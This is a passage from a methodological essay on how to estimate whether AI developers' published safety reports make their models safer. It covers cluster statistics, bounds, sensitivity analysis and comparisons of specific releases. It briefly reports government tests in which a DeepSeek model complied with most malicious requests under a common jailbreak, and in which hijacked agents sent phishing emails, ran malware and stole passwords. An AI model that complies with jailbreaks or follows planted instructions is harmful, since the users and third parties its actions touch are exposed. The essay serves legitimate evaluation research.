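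Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders for the same purpose, and the comparison has the same weakness here. Mythos drew particular attention to cyberattacks, which the act counts among the possible causes of catastrophic risk. Developers may have strengthened safeguards against cyberattacks faster than other safeguards for reasons unrelated to the law, and this would look like an effect of reporting. An estimate based on biological weapons alone would be less exposed to that problem. But a filter built to block requests about biological weapons may also block some everyday harmful requests, which would make the estimate too small.

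## How much can be learned from about a dozen developers?

The 2025 Transparency Index scored 13 companies, and AILuminate's English results covered only seven developers. These companies have released many more models than that, but models from the same developer share training data, staff and safety policies, so they aren't independent observations. A developer's fifth model adds much less information about the effect of publishing than its first.

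### Many models, few developers

Suppose a study tests 40 models from 8 developers, five from each. The harmful compliance rates of two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.8, and each developer publishes reports for all of its models or for none. The variance of the estimated effect is then larger than it would be with 40 unrelated models by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (M − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2

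where M is the number of models per developer and ρ is the correlation. The effective sample is 40 / 4.2, or about 9.5 models. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the same formula under the name "Moulton factor".

A researcher who ignores this will report a standard error about half as large as it should be, so a test that should find a false effect 5% of the time would find one about 34% of the time. MacKinnon and colleagues describe the same problem in US earnings data. When researchers invented laws, assigned them to states at random and treated each worker as independent, the laws appeared to affect earnings far too often.

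Testing more models from the same developers hardly helps. With 100 models from each of the eight, the study would have 800 models but an effective sample of only 10. Suppose individual models' rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and half of the developers publish. The standard error of the gap between publishers and non-publishers is then 9.7 points with five models per developer, and still 9.5 with 100. The study would probably miss an effect of 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the study would need nearly 120 developers in each group.

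### How similar are one developer's models?

The best recent figures concern disclosure rather than safety. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined 26 models that can write code, from 10 developers with one model family each. An AI model scored the evidence in each model's documents on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as privacy, data workers' pay and energy use, from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (evidence an outsider can verify). Its scores matched those of human annotators in an estimated 76% of cases.

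When models were judged on their model cards alone, average scores within a family differed by at most 0.65 points, while family averages ranged from 0.87 for OpenAI's gpt-oss to 2.58 for BigCode. The within-family correlation estimated from the individual card totals is about 0.88, so the 26 models provide roughly as much information as 10 independent ones.

Developers reuse text across models. The cards for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, all from one developer, had the same total score. When Xu and colleagues also read the developer-written documents that the cards referred to, 158 scores rose, but 64 of them reached their new level only because of eight documents that several models shared.

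Safety scores may vary more within a developer than disclosure scores do. On Anthropic's coding test, for instance, the harmful compliance rate halved between two generations of Claude Haiku. But the study would still have too little data. With a within-developer correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the effective sample size for 40 models rises only to about 13.

Different developers' models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images carried less information than three independent models would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same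 company. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs on rough numerical estimates.

These correlations compare errors question by question, so they can't be used directly in the formula above. Some questions are hard for every model, and that difficulty cancels out when publishers' and non-publishers' models answer the same questions. Similar errors would be a bigger problem if the similarity were stronger within one group, for example because several non-publishers had trained their models on the same rival's output.

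### When very few developers publish

The usual remedy is a cluster-robust standard error, which allows for any pattern of similarity among observations from the same developer. It works well with many developers but can fail badly with few. MacKinnon and colleagues advise particular caution when there are 12 or fewer clusters, or when either the treated or the untreated group has six or fewer. Both warnings apply to the eight invented developers. If only one developer publishes, the reported standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more, and adding non-publishers does not correct this.

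*Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (Lau and Li, 2025) gives a valid test for a single publisher that needs only two untreated companies for comparison. But the researcher must specify how variable the publisher's results could be relative to the others'. For a company like Meta, which dropped its report for Llama 4, the researcher would have to decide in advance whether its safety scores normally vary more than its rivals' do, and a few model releases are not enough to establish that.

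### Permutation tests

A permutation test lets the researcher assess the result without a standard error. The researcher holds the observed rates fixed, assumes that publishing has no effect, and calculates how often a random choice of publishers would produce a result at least as extreme as the real one.

In the table of eight developers, the observed rates are 8%, 8%, 8% and 16% for the publishers and 13%, 49%, 49% and 49% for the non-publishers. There are 70 ways to pick four developers from eight. Only two of these sets, the actual publishers and the set in which E replaces D, have an average rate of 10% or less. The p-value is therefore 2 / 70, or 0.029. A researcher who would have been equally interested in a harmful effect should also count the two sets with equally extreme high averages, which doubles the p-value to 0.057.

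Size affects both publication and safety, so it makes more sense to shuffle the labels only among developers of similar size. Three of the four large developers publish and one of the four small ones does, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 possible arrangements. The actual one has the lowest average, so the p-value is 1 / 16, or 0.0625, the smallest this test can produce. The test therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold with these eight developers, even if safety reports eliminate harmful compliance entirely. A study of one publisher among a dozen developers can't reach it either, because the lowest possible p-value is 1 / 12, or 0.083.

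The test treats publication as randomly assigned within each size group. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that permutation tests, though widely believed to be exact, are not exact when treatment wasn't assigned at random. Suppose the reports had done nothing, so that A, B and C had rates of 13% and D had 21%. Five of the 70 sets would then have an average as low as the publishers', for a p-value of 0.071. Selection alone would nearly produce a "significant" result, so a small p-value is evidence against chance but not against selection bias.

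### Bounds on the effect

Another approach is to work out which effects are possible under the assumptions the researcher is willing to make. The economist Charles Manski developed it for causal questions around 1990, and *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) describes the version for the effect on those who chose the treatment.

The publishers in the table average 10%. Their average rate without reports is unknown, but it must be between 0% and 100%. The effect on publishers therefore lies between 10 − 100 = −90 and 10 − 0 = +10 percentage points. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such worst-case bounds often include zero and so are of little practical interest. Here the bounds always include zero because, without further assumptions, the publishers might have had the same rate without reports.

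Each additional assumption narrows the range.

| Assumption | Publishers' average rate without reports | Effect on publishers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −90 to +10 points |
| Publishers would have been no worse than non-publishers | 0% to 40% | −30 to +10 points |
| The same, and publishing did not make publishers' models less safe on average | 10% to 40% | −30 to 0 points |
| Publishers would have improved by 0 to 8 points since their previous models | 12% to 20% | −10 to −2 points |

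The second row uses an assumption that *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) calls monotone treatment selection. Under this assumption, the raw gap of −30 points is the most that publishing can have helped. The assumption is reasonable unless developers mostly publish after scandals, in which case the true effect could be larger.

The last row uses the previous generation of models from the earlier example, in which publishers averaged 20% before any of them published. It assumes that without reports they would have become no less safe, and would have improved by at most the 8 points they had gained one generation earlier. The resulting range excludes zero and contains the true effect of −5. A sceptic can still object that a new training technique might have brought 12 points of progress, but the disagreement is now about a single number, how much publishers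 would have improved without reports, which people who know the industry can discuss.

Bounds also show how much missing results matter. If nobody had tested H, the non-publishers' average could be anywhere from about 28% to 53%, and the lower limit in the second row would fall from −30 to −43. None of these ranges allows for error in the tests themselves.

### How strong would safety culture have to be?

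Sensitivity analysis starts from an estimate and asks how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to erase it. A widely used method comes from Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*. It applies to an ordinary regression and describes the unmeasured trait with two numbers:

- R²ₚ is the share of the variation in publication that the trait explains, after accounting for the measured traits.
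- R²ᵧ is the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains, after accounting for the measured traits and publication.

The largest bias that such a trait can cause is

Bias = SE × √df × √[R²ᵧ × R²ₚ / (1 − R²ₚ)]

where SE is the standard error of the estimate and df is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients in the regression.

For the eight developers, a regression on publication and size gives an estimate of −19 points with a standard error of 6.3. The regression has three coefficients, including the intercept, so df is 5 and SE × √df is 14.0. Suppose that A to E have a strong safety culture and F, G and H do not. This trait would then explain half of the variation in publication that size leaves unexplained, and all of the remaining variation in harmful compliance. The formula gives a bias of 14.0 × √(1 × 0.5 / 0.5) = 14 points, so adding safety culture to the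 regression would move the estimate from −19 to −5, the true effect.

A researcher who can't measure safety culture can still calculate the robustness value. This is the strength at which a trait that explains equal shares of publication and the outcome would reduce the estimate to zero:

Robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f = |t| / √df

The t-value here is −19 / 6.3, or about −3.0, so f is 1.36 and the robustness value is 72%. That value looks reassuring even though nearly three quarters of the estimate is selection bias. With so few developers, one trait can easily explain a large share of the variation in both publication and the outcome. Even a trait assigned by coin toss would explain, on average, about a sixth of the remaining variation in publication and a fifth of that in the outcome.

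The sample is also too small to support the claim of statistical significance, even though the −19 is significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett's tutorial *sensemakr* includes a second version of the robustness value, which measures how strong a trait must be to remove the estimate's significance rather than the whole estimate. This value is zero for these developers, because adding one irrelevant trait to the regression would use up a degree of freedom, and that alone would make the result insignificant.

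Researchers often judge whether a strong confounder is plausible by comparing it with a trait they have measured. An unmeasured trait that explained as much of the variation in publication as size does could shift the estimate by at most 9.9 points, leaving it at −9.1. One that explained twice as much could reduce it to zero. The safety culture in the example explains one and a half times as much of the variation as size does.

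The comparison depends on knowledge from outside the data. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate it with a survey of refugees from Darfur, which they use to estimate how being injured in an attack affected people's attitudes to peace. Within a village, the bombing was crude and the attackers knew little about individuals, although they did target women for sexual violence. A researcher can therefore argue that no unmeasured trait predicted injury as strongly as being female did. There is no similar argument that an AI developer's size predicts publication more strongly than its safety culture does, and the motives for publishing suggest that it may not.

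*How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) cautions that bias from measured traits need not be informative about bias from unmeasured ones. This caution applies especially to a popular method that the economist Emily Oster published in 2019. The method adjusts an estimate based on how far it moves when the researcher adds measured traits, and how much more of the outcome the regression then explains. It assumes that selection on unmeasured traits is proportional to selection on measured ones, and often that the two are equal. In the invented example, adding size moves the estimate from −30 to −19, and the simplest version of Oster's method then corrects it to about −14.5. The true effect is −5, and the correction falls short because safety culture matters more than the method assumes.

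*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) shows that clustering also affects sensitivity analysis, because a regression on individual units can make a result look more fragile than it is. The standard calculation allows for a confounder that explains why one of a company's models is safer than another, which the company's safety culture can't do. In a study of how exposure to rising seas affects support for climate policy, where exposure varied only by county, Strezhnev's correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. A study of system cards can avoid the problem by averaging across each developer's models before running the regression.

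For matched pairs, researchers more often use Rosenbaum bounds, which measure how much the odds of publishing could differ between two apparently identical developers before the result stopped being significant. With only four pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16, so no result can be significant at the 5% level even if the odds are equal.

### When one case is worth more than a regression

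A regression on eight developers leaves out most of what is known about them, because it uses only a rate, a size and whether the company publishes. Its standard error may also be twice as large as the effect it is meant to estimate. Researchers can sometimes learn more about a single release from dates, drafts and test logs.

Suppose a team tests a finished model while drafting its system card and finds a harmful compliance rate of 20%. A manager writes that the company can't publish that figure, postpones the release, and orders more training. The rate on the same test is then 12%. Internal records of these events would be direct evidence that the prospect of publication lowered one model's rate by up to 8 points. The company might have fixed the problem anyway, but the records may also help assess that possibility, for instance if the company had released an earlier model with a similar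 result and no report.

Cases like this are most useful when the competing explanations would produce different evidence. If safety culture were the cause, the order for more training should either not mention the card or come before any discussion of it. METR's private test of Anthropic's internal monitoring is informative for a similar reason, because the discovery of the new vulnerabilities can be traced to that one exercise.

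Close reading can also correct the data that a regression would use. None of the four OLMo model cards that Xu and colleagues examined gives any evidence on emissions, so a dataset built from the cards would show no change between releases. But the technical reports for OLMo and OLMo 2 put emissions at about 70 and 154 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the report for OLMo 3 gives no figure. The developer had stopped disclosing emissions, which a reader would learn only by following the references.

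A single case can show that publishing sometimes changes a developer's conduct, but not how often. Companies are also more likely to open their files when the contents make them look good, so the choice of cases is also subject to selection bias. Researchers could reduce this bias by agreeing with a developer, before anyone knows the results, to examine every release in a given year. Even a few such files would help the statistical work by showing how closely safety culture is linked to the decision to publish, which researchers otherwise have to guess in a sensitivity analysis.

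## What do the existing data on AI labs show?

No published study appears to have estimated the effect of system cards on safety while correcting for selection. Liang and colleagues' experiment on Hugging Face measured downloads, and most other research on AI companies describes who publishes and what their documents contain. Government testers have also compared a few companies' models directly. Even together, these sources don't provide an estimate, but they show the problems a study would have to address, starting with how to decide which releases count as published.

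### Eleven releases

The table below classifies eleven releases from 2025 and 2026, which illustrate the difficulties but are not a representative sample. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The Chinese company Z.ai reported no results on the safeguards of its model GLM-5.2, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

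| Model | Released | Safety report | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Late (September 2025) | The safety tests are in the supplement to a scientific paper |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Late (April 2025) | Google did not regard the first version as a finished release |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | Model card with the release | Meta published no technical report |
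| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Never | OpenAI said the model was not at the frontier |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | Late (August 2025) | Customers had used the model for weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | With the release | None |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | With the release | xAI had only recently begun to publish |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Uncertain | A technical report on capabilities may not count |
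| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | With the release | Anthropic restricted access to the model |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | None by July 2026 | Z.ai did report coding results |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | With the release | OpenAI revised the card within a month |

Some of these entries are based on press reports or on the date printed on a card, which may not be the day the card went online. A study should check each entry against archived copies of the developer's pages.

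If a coder requires a full safety report on release day, there are four publishers among these eleven releases. The count rises to five if the coder accepts Meta's model card, to seven with a sixty-day deadline, and to eight with no deadline.

The right publication deadline depends on the effect under study. In a study of whether expecting to publish makes developers more careful, Grok 4 belongs with the models that have no published report, unless xAI was already planning the card during training. In a study of how customers react to a report, Grok 4 moves to the group with published reports in August.

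Coders also have to decide which sources to check. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* draws on the supplement to a *Nature* paper and on a policy page on the company's website. A coder who read only each model's announcement would miss both and record DeepSeek as disclosing less than it does.

### Good and bad reports

A study has to separate thorough reports from thin ones, as well as establish who published and when. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model cards and finds that technical categories appear in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appear in fewer than half. It describes GPT-5's card as having the most extensive safety tests among the large developers, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave.

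The most detailed grading so far covers a different kind of document, the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These are policies on how the companies will manage catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the highest existing score on each criterion would score 54% overall.

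The scores exclude model cards because a card describes one moment, companies publish very different amounts, and cards vary in depth even within one company. These are good reasons, but the exclusion means that a researcher can't use the scores to grade the report on a particular release.

A framework can also score well without being strict, because the criteria are based on whether a company promises to do something. A company earns marks for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The scores also depend on what the graders value. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A study that used quality scores to measure the dose of publication would rank these two companies differently depending on its source. The audit also discloses that SaferAI had helped G42,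 an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

A more reliable way to code system cards would be to record several plain facts separately, such as whether the card gives the number of test requests, names an outside tester and lists which filters were on. Two people could code these facts without seeing any model's safety results.

### Reports that change after publication

A company may revise a document after a coder has read it. Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable version of the twelve companies' frameworks for *Silent Revision* and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. In eight of those pairs, the company had published some account of its changes, such as a changelog or a blog post.

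Those eight accounts should have covered 392 material changes. For 118 of them (30%), the company's account did not mention even the general kind of commitment that had changed. For another 134, it mentioned the general kind but not what had changed or in which direction. On the stricter reading, which counts both groups as omissions, the accounts left out 64% of the changes. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had sharpened its thresholds.

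Weakenings, removals and relocations made up 75% of the changes to existing commitments, or about 48% of all changes when new commitments are included. On the stricter reading of "silent", companies were silent about 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Companies replaced nine files without changing the version label. Most changes were trivial, but Meta's new file narrowed its framework to exclude models that merely match the most advanced ones. Two researchers who downloaded "version 1.1" in different months could have coded different promises.

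The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu was the only human coder, and the independent checks came from Claude models, whose developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the sample. Two of those models agreed only moderately with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change. The study did not cover system cards, but OpenAI's revisions to the Astra card raise the same problem. A coder can detect any later change by saving each card on release day and computing a digital fingerprint of the file, as Zhu did.

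### DeepSeek's models against American ones

Government tests avoid the problem of missing results because the tester doesn't need the developer's report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

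NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

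The 86-point gap between R1-0528 and the American models is little evidence that system cards improve safety, even though OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more about safety than DeepSeek does. Under the bounds from the previous section, with no further assumptions, the effect of publishing on the American models lies between −92 and +8 points. Assuming that these models would have been no worse than R1-0528 without reports only narrows the range to between −86 and +8.

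The two groups also differ in almost every trait that might matter, as NIST's later tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 make clear.

| Trait | OpenAI and Anthropic | DeepSeek and Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | China |
| Weights | Closed, apart from gpt-oss | Open |
| Capability on NIST's scale | GPT-5.5: 1260 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 800 |
| Resources | Annual revenue far above $500 million | Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 |
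| Filters in the GLM-5.2 safety tests | The developer's own filters, switched on | None added |
| Safety reports | With most major releases | Late, absent or uncertain |

A regression on these four companies could not separate the last row from the others. Comparisons that break the pattern would be more informative. OpenAI published a model card for gpt-oss, an American model with open weights, so comparing it with DeepSeek's models would hold the openness of the weights constant, but NIST's summary gives only one combined figure for the American models. Grok 4, an American model with closed weights, had no report at first. Comparing it with GPT-5, which came out a month later, would remove the differences in country and openness of the weights.

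Matching on capability needs the same care. On NIST's scale, GPT-5.5 has roughly 13 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. The small GPT-5.4 mini, which scores 749, is a much closer match for V4 Pro. A researcher who relied on the developer's own figures would have chosen the wrong peers. Those figures put V4 Pro about level with models released two months before it, whereas NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. NIST had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of those benchmarks were not public.

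NIST also has a stake in how the models rank. A presidential plan directed its center CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and in the announcement of the first results, the commerce secretary said that "American AI dominates". The 94% figure may still be right, but a study by testers without such a stake would be more convincing.

### A non-publisher with some safeguards

GLM-5.2 shows that a developer can do safety work without publishing a safety report. Its developer, Z.ai, reported nothing on safeguards, cyber capability or resistance to hijacking. Yet NIST found that the model refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it withstood automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American ones.

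Other results were worse. The model refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working software exploits without an openly malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

The test settings may account for some of that difference. NIST ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as a customer who downloads the weights might, but tested the American models with the filters that the public gets. GLM-5.2 may behave differently on Z.ai's own service. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the model's refusals, so NIST's figures measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts.

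### xAI before and after

xAI is the best available example of a company that moved from not publishing to publishing. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card, dated one 20 August, and published a card with Grok 4.1 in November. Because xAI stayed American and kept these models closed, comparing it with its own past removes several of the differences that spoil the DeepSeek comparison.

The comparison requires running the same test on Grok 4 as customers first received it and on the models that followed. Grok 4.3's AIR-Bench score from May 2026, which implies a harmful compliance rate of about 23%, supplies part of the "after" figure. Estimating the effect of publishing also requires a score for the original Grok 4 on the same version of the test with the same settings.

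Even with both scores, events other than the card's publication could explain a difference between them. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, which gave xAI a reason to tighten its safeguards whether or not it published. xAI also issued a new version of its framework on the date printed on the card, and California's disclosure law was in force by the time of Grok 4.3.

xAI's written promises did not become stricter as it began to publish. An early draft of its framework contained specific danger thresholds, which the version of August 2025 dropped. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability. Across four revisions between February 2025 and June 2026, Zhu counted 88 material changes, of which 43 weakened or removed a commitment, 23 strengthened one and 22 were new. xAI explained none of these revisions. In the last of them,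 it replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may lie in a standard test (less than half the time) with a general statement about acceptable risk.

Because xAI loosened a promise, a study can't treat the company's first card as a sign that it had become more cautious in every respect. The looser promise doesn't prove, however, that xAI's models became less safe.

### Promises to the White House

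Voluntary commitments raise the same selection problem as voluntary reports. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made promises to the White House that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024.

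Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is possible, because eleven companies scored zero and none earned full marks, so the average could not exceed 20.8%.

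The companies that signed in the first round scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those in the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better, which would be selection rather than an effect of signing. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, predicts the scores even more closely than the signing round does. Its six members all signed in the first round and had the six highest scores. Inflection, the only other first-round company, scored 37%, below the second-round average.

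None of this shows whether the promises changed anything, because the study has no scores for companies that didn't sign. Signatories may have improved no more than comparable non-signatories. The study also lacks a baseline. Its automated search covered anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so a company could get credit for something it did months before it signed.

The scores also depend on disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, so a company could fulfil the other seven privately and still score zero on them. Conversely, most companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, often because they made no models that produce either.

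Eight companies appear in both this study and the audit of frameworks, and their two rankings have a correlation of 0.86. This suggests that a stable trait, such as size, staffing or attitude to disclosure, affects how well a company's documents score. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence that the high-ranking companies are safer.

The promises made in Seoul offer a better starting point, because they allow a comparison between companies that made the same promise. Twelve published a framework, while six others, including Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), had not when the audit appeared. Those six were at least willing to sign, so they may be a better comparison group for the publishers than companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba, which made no such promise. They could still have failed to publish because they had done less safety work.

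### Three explanations and their predictions

Publishers' better results could mean that writing reports improves practice. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* argues that a model card gives developers a natural point at which to check their safeguards. The paper adds that this check works only if release depends on its result, and companies can still release models that lack the safeguards. It also warns that cards can help offenders find the weaker models, so publication could increase harm even if no model's behavior changes.

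Another possibility is that careful developers publish more and would have been just as careful without publishing reports. The pattern of early signatories fits this explanation, and so does the agreement between the two rankings, though neither ranking measures how models behave.

Reports could also replace safety work. A company's testers might spend their time writing a long document to reassure the public, or the company might concentrate on the tests it plans to publish. Chae and colleagues discuss this as "safetywashing", disclosure that creates an appearance of safety without improving safety. Zhu's finding that companies are quieter about weakened promises is consistent with safetywashing. But changelog writers may simply be keen to describe what they have added, and Zhu makes no claim about motives.

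These explanations predict different things, most of which nobody has yet measured.

| Evidence | Reports improve practice | Careful developers publish more | Reports replace safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety before the developer decides to publish | Need not differ from peers' | Already better than peers' | Need not differ from peers' |
| Change after the decision | Better than peers' | Same as peers', or a continuation of an earlier lead | Same as peers' or worse |
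| Private tests of the harms in the report | Improve about as much as the published tests | No extra improvement | Improve less than the published tests |
| Internal records | Drafting the report leads to fixes | Staff plan fixes without mentioning the report | Staff move from testing to writing |
| Change after the developer stops publishing | Worse than peers' | None, unless its culture has also changed | None, or an improvement |

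Comparing private with published tests is probably the easiest of these checks to run. If a developer's reported refusal rate rises by 15 points but its rate on a private set of similar requests rises by only 3, the developer has mostly improved its score on its own test. A similar gap appeared in DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability results, which looked better on the developer's chosen benchmarks than on NIST's.

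More than one explanation can be true at once, so an average effect near zero would not rule out a benefit for some companies.

### A protocol for a study

A study of the effect on publishers could follow the plan below. The researchers would register it publicly before testing any model.

| Element | Plan |
|---|---|
| Unit | The developer, represented every six months by its most capable widely available model |
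| Treatment | The developer's first public report, by release day, with results on harmful requests and at least one dangerous capability |
| Outcome | Harmful compliance rate on 1,000 private requests, with the settings that customers get |
| Peer group | Developers that have not yet published, with models of similar capability and release date |
| Timing | Two models before the decision to publish and two after |
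| Main analysis | Difference-in-differences, with one average per developer before the decision and one after |
| Result against an effect | A 95% interval that excludes an improvement of 5 points or more |

Late reports and legally required reports would each form a separate category. The team would save every document on release day and classify it before seeing the safety results. It would also measure refusals of harmless requests and run open-weight models with and without the developer's recommended filters.

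Researchers should measure capability with outside tests. The plan could require each publisher to have a peer whose model scored within 200 points of the publisher's on NIST's scale and was released within three months of it. A 200-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three. The researchers would exclude publishers without such a peer from the main estimate and report how many they excluded.

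If a company won't share records of when it decided to publish, the researchers should repeat the analysis assuming it decided one model earlier, and report both results. They should also commit in advance to a permutation test, bounds and a sensitivity analysis for safety culture.

The researchers could also check whether publishers improve just as much on harms their reports don't mention, as in the comparison suggested for California's law. Equal improvement would be weak evidence that something broader than the report was the cause.

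The 5-point criterion is hard to meet in a small industry. Suppose a study has four new publishers and eight peers, and the changes in developers' rates from one period to the next have a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error is then about 3.7 points. An estimate of −5 would have a 95% interval from about −13 to +3. An estimate of zero would have an interval from about −8 to +8, which would rule out a 10-point cut in harmful compliance from reports, but not a 5-point cut. Ruling out a 5-point cut with an estimate of zero would take about 13 developers in each group.
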